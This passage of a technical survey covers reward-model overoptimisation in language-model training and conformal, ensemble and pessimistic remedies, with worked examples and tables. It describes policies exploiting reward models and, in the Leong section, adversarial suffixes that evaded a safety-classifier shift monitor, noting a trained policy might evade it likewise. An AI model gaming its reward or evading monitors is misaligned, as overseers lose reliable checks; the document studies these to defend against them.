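The best variational model beat the Bradley–Terry model by 12 questions out of 500, which could be chance. It was also given eight examples of right and wrong mathematical reasoning, which the Bradley–Terry model was not. The stronger penalty, λ = 0.5, did worse than the weaker one, though it should have done better if restraining the gap were what helped. The correlation between reward and correctness was 0.69 for the best variational model and 0.66 for the Bradley–Terry model, but the researchers measured it on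 answers that the policy had written before training.

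## Can conformal methods give guarantees when the policy causes the shift?

Temperature scaling and margins can make a scorer more useful, but they don't limit how often it will be wrong. Conformal prediction does, by using labelled cases to set a threshold with a known error rate. This guarantee holds however poor the scorer is, but it requires an assumption about the data that policy optimisation violates.

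### One threshold from 99 labelled cases

Suppose a scorer predicts the rating, from 0 to 10, that people will give a response. A developer takes 99 responses from the reference policy, asks people to rate them, and works out how much the scorer overrated each one. The 90th smallest of these errors is 1.5. The developer can then say that the scorer will overrate the next response by at most 1.5, and such statements will be right at least 90% of the time. If the predicted rating is 8, the real one should be at least 6.5.

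This follows from ranking the new response's error with the other 99. If the 100 cases are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint distribution, the new error is equally likely to have any rank. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case it is no larger than the threshold. In general, the threshold is the ⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉th smallest of N errors, where α is the allowed error rate and 1 − α is the coverage. Researchers call this method split conformal prediction because the developer splits off labelled cases not used to train the scorer.

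The argument doesn't depend on the scorer's quality, but a bad scorer produces a large threshold. If the 90th error were 7, a predicted rating of 8 would guarantee only a rating of at least 1.

The 90% is also an average, so if a tenth of prompts are legal questions, the scorer could be wrong about all of them and right about everything else. The actual coverage also varies depending on which 99 cases the developer labelled, with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points.

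### What a policy update breaks

After an update, the 99 labelled responses come from the old policy and the next response comes from the new one, so the next response's error is no longer equally likely to take each of the 100 positions. It will probably be near the top, because optimisation favours responses that the scorer overrates.

The same problem arises outside language models. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) studies a self-driving car among pedestrians who react to it. Each update to the car's policy changes how the pedestrians behave, which breaks exchangeability. For language models, *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) reports that changing only the settings used to run a model, while its weights stay the same, can invalidate a conformal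 threshold, even on the same tasks.

The shift can reduce coverage by at most the total variation distance between the distributions of the labelled cases and the new cases. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event, so it is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability*, prove a more general bound in which each labelled case has a fixed weight, so a developer can give less weight to cases that probably differ more from the new one.

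For best-of-n sampling, the distance is the largest value of u − uⁿ for u between 0 and 1. The table applies this to a threshold with 90% coverage on the reference policy. The last column gives the actual coverage if half of the variance in scores comes from true quality and half from normally distributed noise, as in the earlier example of the optimiser's curse.

| n | Total variation distance | Guaranteed coverage | Actual coverage in the example |
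|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 65% | 83% |
| 4 | 0.47 | 43% | 74% |
| 10 | 0.70 | 20% | 60% |
| 100 | 0.95 | None | 26% |

The guarantee is already weak at n = 4 and is gone at n = 100. Actual coverage falls more slowly, but a developer who used the original threshold at n = 100 would be wrong in about three quarters of cases.

Correia and Louizos (2025) note in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* that the total variation distance is impractical to estimate without knowing the two probability densities. For language models, both can be computed, so a developer can estimate the distance without labels by sampling responses from the new policy and averaging max(0, 1 − π_old/π_new).

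Tighter bounds exist because the guarantee depends on how much the scorer's errors change, not how much the responses do. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. In one of its examples, the total variation bound gives no guarantee, while the new bound still allows a 90% guarantee. But a developer would have to label some of the new policy's responses to measure the scorer's errors on them, and could then use those labels to set a new threshold instead.

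### Weighting the old cases

A developer who knows how the policy has changed can correct for the resulting shift. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) gives each labelled case an importance weight equal to its probability under the new distribution divided by its probability under the old one.

Suppose 9 of the 99 labelled responses are bulleted lists, and training raises the share of lists from about 10% to 50%. Each list gets a weight of 5 and each other response a weight of about 0.56, so the lists have a total weight of 45 and the rest have a total weight of 50. The next response also gets a weight, and because its error is unknown, the method treats that error as infinitely large. If the next response is a list, its weight of 5 brings the total to 100, and the threshold is the error at which the cumulative weight, added from the smallest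 error upwards, reaches 90.

According to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), this requires that the shift change only which inputs occur, not how likely each label is for a given input, and that the developer know the ratio. Policy-induced shift fits these conditions unusually well, because people's opinion of a text shouldn't depend on which policy wrote it, and a developer with access to both policies can compute the ratio from their token probabilities.

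Unfortunately, weighting leaves much less usable data. *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) describes a common rule of thumb for the effective sample size:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

Under best-of-n sampling, a response at percentile u has a weight of n uⁿ⁻¹. The average weight is 1 and the average squared weight is n² / (2n − 1), so N labelled responses have an effective sample size of about N(2n − 1)/n². For 1,000 responses, this is 750 at n = 2, 190 at n = 10 and 20 at n = 100.

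With only 99 labelled responses, the method fails completely at n = 100. A typical winner has a weight of about 50, a third of the total including its own weight. The method treats the winner's error as infinite, so no finite threshold can reach 90% of the weight.

KL-regularised training can reduce the effective sample size even more than best-of-n sampling. If the reference policy's scores are normally distributed, the average squared weight under the exact KL-regularised optimum is exp(2 KL). At a KL divergence of 3.6 nats, the same as for best-of-100 sampling, 1,000 labelled responses would have an effective sample size below one. Weighting also cannot make up for high-scoring responses that are missing from the labelled data.

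A few large weights can have little effect on the effective size of the labelled set. In an example from *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026), a very rare group has a weight of about 21 and everything else has a weight of about 0.99. Bounds that scale with the largest weight treat the labelled set as 21 times smaller, but by the rule of thumb its effective size falls by only about a sixth.

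### When the weights are unknown

A company that filters users' prompts can't compute how likely each prompt was last month or is today, so it has to estimate the weights. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested such estimates with four harm classifiers. The shifts were in prompts, not in a policy's responses, but a developer without access to a policy's probabilities would also have to estimate the weights.

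Leong's system first checks for a shift by comparing a classifier's most recent 100 or 200 scores with a fixed reference sample. It raises an alarm if the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between them gets too large. Each test stream contained 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from a different source, such as paraphrased harmful prompts or known jailbreaks. All 800 streams eventually triggered an alarm. In 86.8% of them, the alarm came after the change and a matching stream without any change triggered no alarm. With the 100-score window, the average delay was about 40 prompts.

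These shifts were easy to detect because most of the new prompts were harmful and all of the reference prompts were harmless. Ordinary variety among harmless prompts also caused problems. When Leong gave one classifier a mixture of them from several sources, including code and creative writing, the false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%.

Leong tested 22 harmful prompts with suffixes optimised to make one of the classifiers, a fine-tuned DeBERTa model, rate them as safe. The monitor on DeBERTa's scores failed to raise an alarm in 38 of 40 runs, because most of the prompts' scores looked like those of harmless prompts. The sample is small, but a policy trained to lower its harm score might evade this kind of monitor in the same way.

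To estimate the weights after an alarm, the system trains a logistic regression on the classifier's embeddings to tell old prompts from new ones, then uses the resulting odds, limited to between 0.1 and 10. The output for each prompt is a set containing "safe", "harmful", both or neither, and the aim is for 90% of the sets to contain the true label.

For three of the four classifiers, all 300 labelled cases received the minimum weight of 0.1, so the weighting had almost no effect. The embeddings had between 768 and 4,096 dimensions, and with so few labelled cases the logistic regression could separate old prompts from new ones perfectly. It therefore gave every labelled case a very low probability of coming from the new distribution. Because the weights were equal, the effective sample size was 300 out of 300, which would look ideal to a developer who checked only that number.

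Reducing the embeddings to 32 dimensions before estimating the weights raised coverage on one type of shift, a switch to known jailbreak prompts, from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard 3 and from 69% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. With 128 dimensions, the weights for both models collapsed again. Leong did not measure whether the reduction restores coverage on the other types of shift.

Even these gains are hard to interpret. All the labelled cases were harmless and all the new ones were harmful, so the labels shifted along with the text, which the theory behind weighting does not cover. Leong also did not measure the size of the sets. A set containing both "safe" and "harmful" always includes the true label, but the developer cannot use it to tell which label is correct.

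### When the labelled data shape the policy

Standard weighting also assumes that the new distribution does not depend on the labelled cases. Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022) drop this assumption in *Conformal Prediction Under Feedback Covariate Shift for Biomolecular Design*. Biologists often measure some proteins, fit a model to the results and use it to choose which proteins to make next. The measurements therefore influence which proteins the model evaluates. Fannjiang and colleagues call this feedback covariate shift and extend conformal prediction to cover it. RLHF has a similar loop, because the preference labels influence which responses the reward model scores next.

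Such methods give valid error rates for one given policy, but using them to choose between policies breaks the guarantee. Suppose a developer estimates the harm rates of ten candidate policies from the same labelled data, then picks the most heavily optimised one that seems safe. This favours policies whose harm rates happened to be underestimated, which is another case of the optimiser's curse.

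### Capping how far the policy can move

Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, make that choice part of the conformal procedure. The developer starts with a safe policy π₀, whose average loss is at most α, and an optimised policy π whose safety is unknown. The loss could be 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise. A cap λ defines a policy in between:

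π_λ(y) ∝ min(π(y), λ π₀(y))

The method caps each response's probability under the optimised policy at λ times its probability under the safe policy, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. A very small λ gives the safe policy, and a very large λ gives the optimised policy.

Suppose the safe policy gives detailed answers 10% of the time and cautious ones 90%, and optimisation reverses these shares. Suppose also that 20% of detailed answers and 1% of cautious ones are harmful.

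| Cap λ | Detailed answers | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.11 (safe policy) | 10% | 2.9% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 7.3% |
| 0.9 | 47% | 10.0% |
| 3 | 75% | 15.3% |
| 9 (optimised policy) | 90% | 18.1% |

If the developer tolerates a harm rate of 10%, the best cap is 0.9. (Caps below 1 make sense because of the rescaling.)

The developer doesn't know these harm rates, so the method estimates them from labelled responses that the safe policy wrote. Each response i has a loss ℓᵢ and a weight wᵢ for its change in probability under the capped policy. The cap must satisfy

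Σ wᵢ ℓᵢ + w_max B ≤ α

where B is the largest possible loss. The weights, including w_max, are scaled to sum to 1. The second term is a precaution for the next response, which the method assumes will have the largest possible weight and the largest possible loss. With 99 labelled responses that matched the true shares exactly, this precaution would lower the cap in the example from 0.9 to about 0.47, and the harm rate would be 7%.

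The search for the cap starts at the safest value and stops just before the first value that fails. Earlier methods for controlling an average loss required each case's loss to move in only one direction as the setting changed, but a policy's harm rate might rise as the cap loosens, then fall, then rise again. Prinster and colleagues therefore accept a cap only if every smaller cap also passes.

The developer produces a response by rejection sampling, drawing from the optimised policy and accepting the draw with probability min(1, λ π₀/π), and repeating until one is accepted. At a cap of 0.9, this accepts every cautious answer and one in ten detailed answers, so each response takes about five draws. With a small cap, drawing from the safe policy and accepting with probability min(1, π/(λ π₀)) can be faster. Neither policy needs retraining if the developer later changes the tolerance.

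### What the cap guarantees

The theorem limits the average loss of the capped policy:

average loss ≤ α + max(α, B − α) ε

Here ε measures how much the chosen cap depends on any single labelled case. If replacing one case changes the cap by 2% on average, a target of 10% becomes a guarantee of 11.8%.

The precaution for the next response helps protect against rare failures. Even if none of the labelled responses is harmful, w_max B must stay below α. With α = 0.1, the policy can make any response at most about 11 times as common as under the safe policy if there are 99 labelled responses, and about 111 times if there are 1,000. If the safe policy gives a particular dangerous response once in 10,000 tries, the capped policy based on 99 labels gives it at most about once in 900.

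If no response can become more than 111 times as common, the KL divergence can't exceed log 111, or 4.7 nats. Raising that limit by 2.3 nats would take ten times as many labels. This resembles the result in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that the KL budget should grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

The guarantee assumes that the developer already has a policy whose average loss is below α and can compute both policies' probabilities. It also assumes that any response one policy can produce is possible under the other, and that the prompts come from the same distribution as before. When the policy goes through several rounds of improvement, the exact weights also require a sum over every ordering of the data, which is too slow to compute. Prinster and colleagues approximate this sum by treating all past policies as one mixture, and they estimate the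 largest weight from a sample, so the theorem does not strictly cover the procedure they ran.

One of their three main experiments tests their generalised method for controlling an average loss, but not the policy cap. The method filtered GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers to medical questions, removing claims whose confidence was below a threshold. The share of false claims among those it kept stayed at or below the target for every target tested. It also kept at least as many true claims as the competing methods, and often many more.

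In another experiment, a model selected which examples to learn from in three datasets, on robot arms, aerofoil noise and healthcare use. The selection favoured examples with uncertain predictions, but the researchers had marked some examples as off limits. The cap kept violations at the target of 20% while the model's prediction error fell, in some cases to a lower level than without the cap.

The experiment most similar to language-model training used a 14-million-parameter model to write sequences of 32 symbols, scored by an artificial test function that imitates protein design. After each round, the researchers trained the model further with DPO. Without the cap, more than 80% of its sequences soon broke the function's rules. The cap controlled violations, and moderate caps, which still allowed violations in more than 60% of sequences, slightly improved the best results because the model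 wasted fewer attempts. No experiment applied the cap to a chatbot trained with a reward model, or to harm rates of a few per cent.

### Widening the threshold before each update

Another approach leaves the policy unchanged and widens the threshold to cover the largest shift the next update could cause. In the self-driving example, suppose 90% of pedestrians stay within 1.5 metres of their predicted path under the current policy. If the update can move any pedestrian by at most 0.2 metres, a threshold of 1.7 metres still covers at least 90% of them under the next policy. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues recalibrate after each update, using new data collected by running the new policy. They derive the limit on the pedestrians' movement from how strongly pedestrians and car can react to each other.

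In *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to controllers that use the conformal threshold as a safety margin. The threshold depends on the policy that produced the data, but changing the threshold also changes the policy. In an example they construct, the policy used for calibration is always safe, but a controller built with the resulting threshold can violate its safety guarantee.

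A similar limit is hard to find for language models, because a small change in a policy's parameters can change one early word and then the whole response. A developer could instead limit the total variation distance between the old and new policies. If an update moves the policy by at most 0.02, a threshold set for 92% coverage still covers at least 90% afterwards. But these allowances add up, and the developer eventually needs new labels, since guaranteeing 90% coverage after five such updates would require setting the original threshold for 100%.

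### Recalibrating during training

New labels are easy to get when a program can check the answers. *C-GRPO* (Fayyazi, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) uses conformal thresholds to decide how many answers to sample for each problem during GRPO training. It starts with 2 and increases the total to 4, 8, 16 and then 32, stopping early if only one answer remains plausible, whereas ordinary GRPO might always draw 32.

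For mathematics and science, the method sets a threshold in the usual conformal way, using the scores of the right answers to 200 problems. An answer's score is the share of the policy's samples that went to more common answers, plus a random part of the answer's own share. For a new problem, every answer that scores below the threshold counts as plausible.

Every 50 training steps, the threshold is refitted using the current policy's new answers to the 200 problems. The calibration answers and the next training answers then come from the same policy, so exchangeability holds again, but it weakens until the next recalibration. *Conformal Prediction-Enabled Sequence-level Policy Optimization for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) also uses conformal prediction in training, with a continually updated buffer of scores.

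On six benchmarks, C-GRPO used 49% to 70% fewer training samples than GRPO with groups of 32, with no clear difference in accuracy. Coverage at the end of training was within a percentage point of its target on all six. But some targets were low, because the method lowers them for problems the policy often can't solve. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the target was 44%.

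Six rounds of recalibration used 38,400 sampled answers, as many as ordinary GRPO would draw in 300 steps with four problems per step and 32 answers per problem. This added little time when Fayyazi and colleagues generated the answers in large batches, but recalibration took 36% to 47% of training time in a short test of their released code.

The theorem also limits errors only at each sample size separately, where C-GRPO stops on a wrong answer for at most a share δ of all problems. With five sample sizes, the total could reach 5δ, or 60% at δ = 0.12. A stricter version would limit the total to δ, but the reported experiments did not use it. Even that version would limit wrong stops as a share of all problems, not of the problems on which the method stopped. If it stopped on only 30% of problems, a limit of 12% would allow 40% of those stops to be wrong.

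Fayyazi and colleagues also measured what happens without recalibration when the questions change. They trained and calibrated a policy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with a target of 88%, then tested its threshold on other benchmarks:

| Test questions | Estimated total variation distance | Stated lower bound | Measured coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.00 | 87.5% | 87.9% |
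| MATH-Algebra | 0.06 | 81.5% | 83.6% |
| MATH-500 | 0.15 | 72.5% | 76.8% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.29 | 58.5% | 70.4% |

The measured coverage is useful evidence of how quickly a threshold can fail. The stated lower bounds are not guarantees, because Fayyazi and colleagues estimated the distances from a few features, such as how often the policy solves the problems and how many words the problems share. Very different sets of questions can look similar on these features. Anyone can tell a school arithmetic problem from a graduate science question almost every time, so the true distance must be close to 1 and the true bound close to zero. The experiment also changed the questions while keeping the policy fixed, so it does not measure shift caused by the policy.

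### An error rate against which labels?

All these guarantees limit how often a method disagrees with the labels the developer collected. Labels from an answer key are close to the truth, but human ratings may not be, and optimisation can widen the gap between the ratings and the truth.

Suppose annotators notice 90% of the safe policy's factual errors but only 30% of the optimised policy's, which are subtler and more confidently worded. If a conformal method holds the share of responses with a labelled error at 5%, the true share is 5.6% for the safe policy and 16.7% for the optimised one. This can happen even when all the method's assumptions hold. If annotators judge a given response the same way whichever policy wrote it, the weights are correct and the 5% guarantee holds for labelled errors.

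A guarantee based on a harm classifier's labels covers only the classifier's verdicts, just as a limit on a cost model's score covers only the score. More labels from the same classifier would make the estimated error rate more precise, but it would still be measured against the classifier's verdicts rather than actual harm.

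## Do uncertainty penalties and fresh labels help where recalibration fails?

If two responses have the same score, temperature scaling gives them the same corrected score, even if the reward model was trained on thousands of examples like the first and none like the second. An uncertainty penalty can separate them by lowering the scores of unfamiliar responses. This approach, called pessimism, needs no new labels. The more direct remedy is to have people judge responses from the current policy.

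### Estimating uncertainty

The most common way to estimate a reward model's uncertainty is to use an ensemble, a group of reward models trained on the same preferences with different random seeds. Where their scores differ, at least some of them must be wrong. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten reward models with identical data and settings, and the models' scores for one short answer about who created Superman varied widely.

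Several large models take up a lot of memory, so the members of many ensembles share most of the network and differ only in a small output layer, or head. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) compared a three-headed model with three separate models in PPO training. The policies reached similar gold scores, and the three-headed model needed one pass through the preference data instead of three.

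A Bayesian last layer needs only one head. The score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the response's embedding z, and the method estimates a range of plausible weights instead of a single best set. In the version that *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods, uses, the uncertainty of a score is

u = √(zᵀ H⁻¹ z)

The matrix H grows with the number of training pairs and with how much the two responses in each pair differ. If z is just the count of supporting details, H is the sum of the squared differences in that count plus a constant, say 1. If 99 training pairs differ by one detail each, H is 100, and the value of six extra details is uncertain by 6/√100, or 0.6 points. With three such pairs, H is 4 and the uncertainty is 3 points.

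The arbitrary zero point of reward scores can distort uncertainty penalties. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, point out that ensemble members may disagree about a score only because their scores for that prompt are offset by different constants. Suppose one model gives responses A and B scores of 1 and 2, and another gives them 2 and 1. If a developer uses the lower score for each response, they tie. Adding 10 to both of the second model's scores changes none of its predicted preferences, but B now wins by 2 to 1. Subtracting 10 instead makes A win. *RewardUQ* reduces the problem by training its ensembles to keep scores centred on zero. Xu, Lu and colleagues instead estimate the uncertainty of the difference between two responses' scores, where the constant cancels.

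### From uncertainty to a lower reward

Hahami and colleagues derive a penalty by imagining an adversary. Let p be the distribution of plausible rewards for a response. The adversary can replace it with a worse distribution Q, but pays β for every nat of KL divergence between them:

effective reward = min over Q of { E_Q[r] + β KL(Q ‖ p) }

The adversary's best choice is Q*(r) = p(r) exp(−r/β) / Z, where Z = E_p[exp(−r/β)] makes the probabilities sum to 1. The log of the ratio Q*/p is −r/β − log Z. Substituting this into the KL term makes the two terms in r cancel:

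E_Q*[r] + β E_Q*[−r/β − log Z] = −β log E_p[exp(−r/β)]

If p is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the expectation on the right is exp(−μ/β + σ²/(2β²)), and so

effective reward = μ − σ²/(2β)

When β is very large, the adversary can hardly change anything, so the effective reward is the mean. As β approaches zero, the effective reward approaches the lowest plausible value. The formula therefore connects the ensemble's average score, its minimum, and its average minus a multiple of the variance, which *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) had tested as separate rules.

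Suppose four reward models score response A at 2.2, 2.1, 1.9 and 1.8, and response B at 4, 4, 1 and 1. The sample variances are 0.03 and 3.

| Rule | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.00 | 2.50 |
| Exact formula, β = 1 | 1.99 | 1.64 |
| Normal formula, β = 1 | 1.98 | 1.00 |
| Exact formula, β = 0.1 | 1.90 | 1.07 |
| Normal formula, β = 0.1 | 1.83 | −12.50 |
| Minimum | 1.80 | 1.00 |

The mean favours B, but every pessimistic rule reverses the choice. The reversal is good if the two models that gave B a score of 1 are right, but the penalty rejects the better response if the other two are right.

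At β = 0.1, the normal formula gives B an effective reward of −12.5, although no model scored it below 1. Developers often use a KL coefficient this small, and if they use the same value for the penalty, the formula can be far too pessimistic. Hahami and colleagues show the same problem with a ten-model example and note that the two coefficients need not be equal. They still recommend the normal formula as a default, because a handful of models is too few to estimate anything more detailed than the variance. With five models, even the variance estimate has a typical error of about 71%.

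The penalty also allows temperature scaling to change which response best-of-n sampling picks, which it can't do in ordinary best-of-n. For example, dividing all the scores by a temperature of 4 divides their means by 4 but their variances by 16. At β = 1, the normal formula then gives A a score of 0.50 and B a score of 0.53, so B wins again.

Uncertainty alone doesn't justify a penalty. Hahami and colleagues also give a Bayesian derivation that ends with μ + σ²/(2β), which adds a bonus for uncertainty. If p is correct and the developer cares only about average reward, the right score is μ, the posterior mean, which Smith and Winkler recommend. The argument for a penalty is that bad responses may do more harm than good ones do good, or that optimisation may lead to responses for which p is too optimistic.

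### Errors that all the models share

Pessimism can work very well when errors are independent. Banerjee and colleagues simulated a choice among three options, where the worst option had the least reliable reward estimate. A policy that ignored reliability did worse than random choice 39% of the time. A policy that accounted for the variance of each estimate did worse than random only 0.15% of the time. The simulation gave this second policy the correct variances, and the errors in the estimates were independent.

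Reward models trained on the same labels are much less independent. The example could also include a response C, a long and confident answer with a subtle mistake, whose true reward is 1. If the annotators tended to prefer confident answers, the four models might score it at 3.1, 3.0, 3.0 and 2.9. The variance is below 0.01, so the penalty is almost zero, and C beats A and B under every rule in the table.

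Each model's error has a part shared with the other models and an individual part. The variance of the models' scores reflects only the individual part, however many models the ensemble contains. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* notes that taking the minimum score helps only if at least one model doesn't overrate the response.

Ensembles have reduced reward hacking without ending it, probably because their members share errors. Hahami and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Eisenstein and colleagues, *Helping or Herding?*, which found this partial reduction for both best-of-n sampling and PPO. Taking the minimum of the members' scores could even do worse than averaging them when the ensemble was small or its members' errors were correlated.

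A Bayesian last layer has a similar weakness. In the example with supporting details, it assumes that every detail is worth the same. Its uncertainty of 0.6 points therefore covers errors in that value, but not the possibility that people stop wanting more details after the third.

### Testing the estimates

*RewardUQ* compared four methods: an ensemble of 20 small heads, an ensemble of eight LoRA adapters (small sets of added weights), a Bayesian last layer, and a DPO-trained model that repeats each prediction 20 times with random activations switched off. The models had 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters and were trained on three preference datasets.

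*RewardUQ* found an ECE below 0.1 on RewardBench for all four methods at the two model sizes it examined most closely. Each method also produced upper and lower bounds on the preference probability, and the observed frequencies rarely fell outside them. Wide bounds pass that test easily, since bounds of 0 and 1 can never fail, so *RewardUQ* also ranked the methods by how often they were confidently right or confidently wrong. No method was consistently best. Whether the underlying model had already been trained as a reward model mattered more than the choice of method, especially for the Bayesian layer and the small heads.

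*RewardUQ* makes two claims about overconfidence that appear to conflict. It attributes the diminishing returns from larger models to their greater overconfidence, but later reports that smaller models are slightly overconfident when they express a clear preference. The first claim seems to concern confident mistakes, where the reward intervals of the two responses don't overlap, and the second concerns the preference probabilities. Both could be true, but the paper does not reconcile them.

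All these tests used fixed responses because the researchers wanted to study the uncertainty estimates separately from policy training. A penalty can help only if the uncertainty rises when the policy learns to exploit the reward model, and good calibration on RewardBench is little evidence that it will.

### Pessimism in best-of-n sampling

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, tested a penalty on heavily selected responses. They trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal activations on ordinary responses from the policy. The network predicts poorly on unusual responses, so they subtracted a multiple of its squared error from the reward score. Training the network requires only prompts and sampled responses, not labels.

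The policy was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and Yu and colleagues trained the network only on responses to GSM8K, the school mathematics problems. They then selected the best of up to 512 responses on GSM8K, on the harder problems of MATH-500 and on BIG-Bench Hard, a varied set of reasoning tasks. The table gives the accuracy of the selected answers:

| Test | Selection by | Highest at any n | At n = 512 |
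|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Reward | 79.3% | 71.5% |
| | Penalty | 81.3% | 80.3% |
| | Both | 82.6% | 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | Reward | 11.5% | 8.5% |
| | Penalty | 13.6% | 11.9% |
| | Both | 12.3% | 10.1% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Reward | 17.3% | 1.7% |
| | Penalty | 22.9% | 22.1% |
| | Both | 18.5% | 11.0% |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K, where combining it with the reward gave the best results. On the other two tests, the penalty worked best alone, because the reward model's scores were so misleading that choosing the most ordinary response was better than using them at all. Using the penalty alone is a useful fallback in such cases, but it doesn't correct the scores.

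The penalty may also work partly by favouring a familiar format. In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, the reward model ranked an answer first out of 1,000 although it was wrong and not in the required format. The penalty moved it down to 996th. A wrong answer in the usual format would resemble the network's training data much more closely.

The penalty was less effective when the networks predicted more accurately. Larger networks had about half the prediction error of small ones, but final accuracy was 78% to 80% with the larger networks and 81% to 82% with the small ones. Yu and colleagues suggest that the larger networks also learned to predict the activations of unusual responses, so prediction error no longer identified those responses.

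### Training a pessimistic reward model

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, build the pessimism into the reward model itself. Their method, PET, fine-tunes an ordinary reward model by repeatedly drawing 64 responses to a prompt and finding the one with the highest score. It then lowers that score relative to a reference response. The loss is

average of [r(winner) − r(reference)] + λ × preference loss

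The second term is the usual Bradley–Terry loss on the labelled pairs, weighted by λ. Lowering the winner's high score increases this loss if the labels support that score, so the score stays high. If the data don't support it, PET can lower the score with little increase in the loss.

They trained policies with one billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, with and without a KL penalty. A larger language model compared the summaries with ones written by people:

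| Reward model | KL penalty | Win rate | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | No | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | Yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
| Pessimistic | No | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Without the KL penalty, the policy trained on the ordinary reward model collapsed, while the one trained on PET's pessimistic reward model did well despite moving very far from the reference policy. This is strong evidence that PET removed many of the errors PPO would otherwise exploit. But PET's best win rate was only 0.6 points higher than the ordinary reward model's with a KL penalty. In direct comparisons with six other policies, PET's policy won between 50.1% and 72.0% of the time.

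The pessimistic model also did better in best-of-n sampling, with win rates of 37% to 39% for n between 16 and 128, compared with 28% to 34% for the ordinary model. The ordinary model's win rate was still rising at n = 128, so this test provides little evidence about overoptimisation.

PET is designed to make some scores too low, so its reward model could produce better policies and still be worse calibrated. The study doesn't report calibration error. The same risk applies to any penalised score, so a developer who also needs calibrated probabilities should keep the original scores.

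Penalising each response separately can be more cautious than necessary. Suppose one uncertain weight, between −1 and 1, is added to the reward of formal responses and subtracted from the reward of casual ones. Separate penalties lower both rewards by 1, the worst case for each. But the weight can't lower both rewards at once, and if the policy writes each kind half the time, its average reward doesn't depend on the weight. In *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024) therefore look for the plausible last-layer weights that minimise the policy's average reward relative to a set of reference responses. They report that this produced better policies than separate penalties in an evaluation that included human judgements.

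### Asking a stronger judge

A developer can have a stronger model judge uncertain cases instead of lowering their scores. Xu, Lu and colleagues trained a fast reward model that compares two responses directly and estimates how far the pair is from its training data. Pairs above an uncertainty threshold go to DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model that reasons before judging them.

They tested this on RM-Bench, where a reward model has to prefer correct content even when the wrong answer has a more attractive style. For comparison, they sent the same number of pairs to the judge at random:

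| Share sent to the judge | Accuracy, uncertain pairs sent | Accuracy, random pairs sent |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% |
| 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| 100% | 88.1% | 88.1% |

The uncertainty estimate clearly helped find the mistakes, but it was far from perfect. When less than half of the pairs were sent to the judge, accuracy was still six points below the judge's own.

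The benefits for a trained policy were smaller. An 8-billion-parameter policy trained using only the fast reward model won 28.1% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests. The win rate rose to 29.8% when the judge decided the 18.3% of pairs with the highest uncertainty, and to 28.5% when it decided a similar number of random pairs. Sending a random 6.4% of pairs to the judge gave 26.5%, worse than never using it, so differences of a point or two could be noise.

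Xu, Lu and colleagues deliberately ignore uncertainty that comes from people disagreeing, because a stronger judge can't settle a question of taste. But they treat the judge's verdicts as nearly certain unless it declares a tie. The judge, DeepSeek-R1, was right on only 79% of the hardest pairs in RM-Bench, so the resulting rewards are overconfident where correcting the fast model matters most. Familiar-looking pairs aren't sent to the judge, so it can't correct errors on them.

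### Labelling the current policy's responses

Meta used repeated labelling for Llama 2 in 2023. Annotators compared responses in weekly batches, and Meta collected comparisons of responses from the latest versions of the chat model before each new round of tuning. Its researchers had found that a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly on responses from a newer policy.

The main advantage of on-policy labels is that they cover the responses that optimisation has made common. In the earlier best-of-n example, the overrated responses that score 0.99 are so rare under the reference policy that labelling its samples reveals little about them. Labelling 100 winners of best-of-100 sampling would include about 63 of these responses, about 25 of them good.

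The developer could then use histogram binning, or another correction that can change the order of scores, to lower this group's score from 0.99 to about 0.40. Best-of-100 sampling on the corrected scores would almost always pick a response from the group that scores 0.80, and the share of good responses would rise from 55% to 80%.

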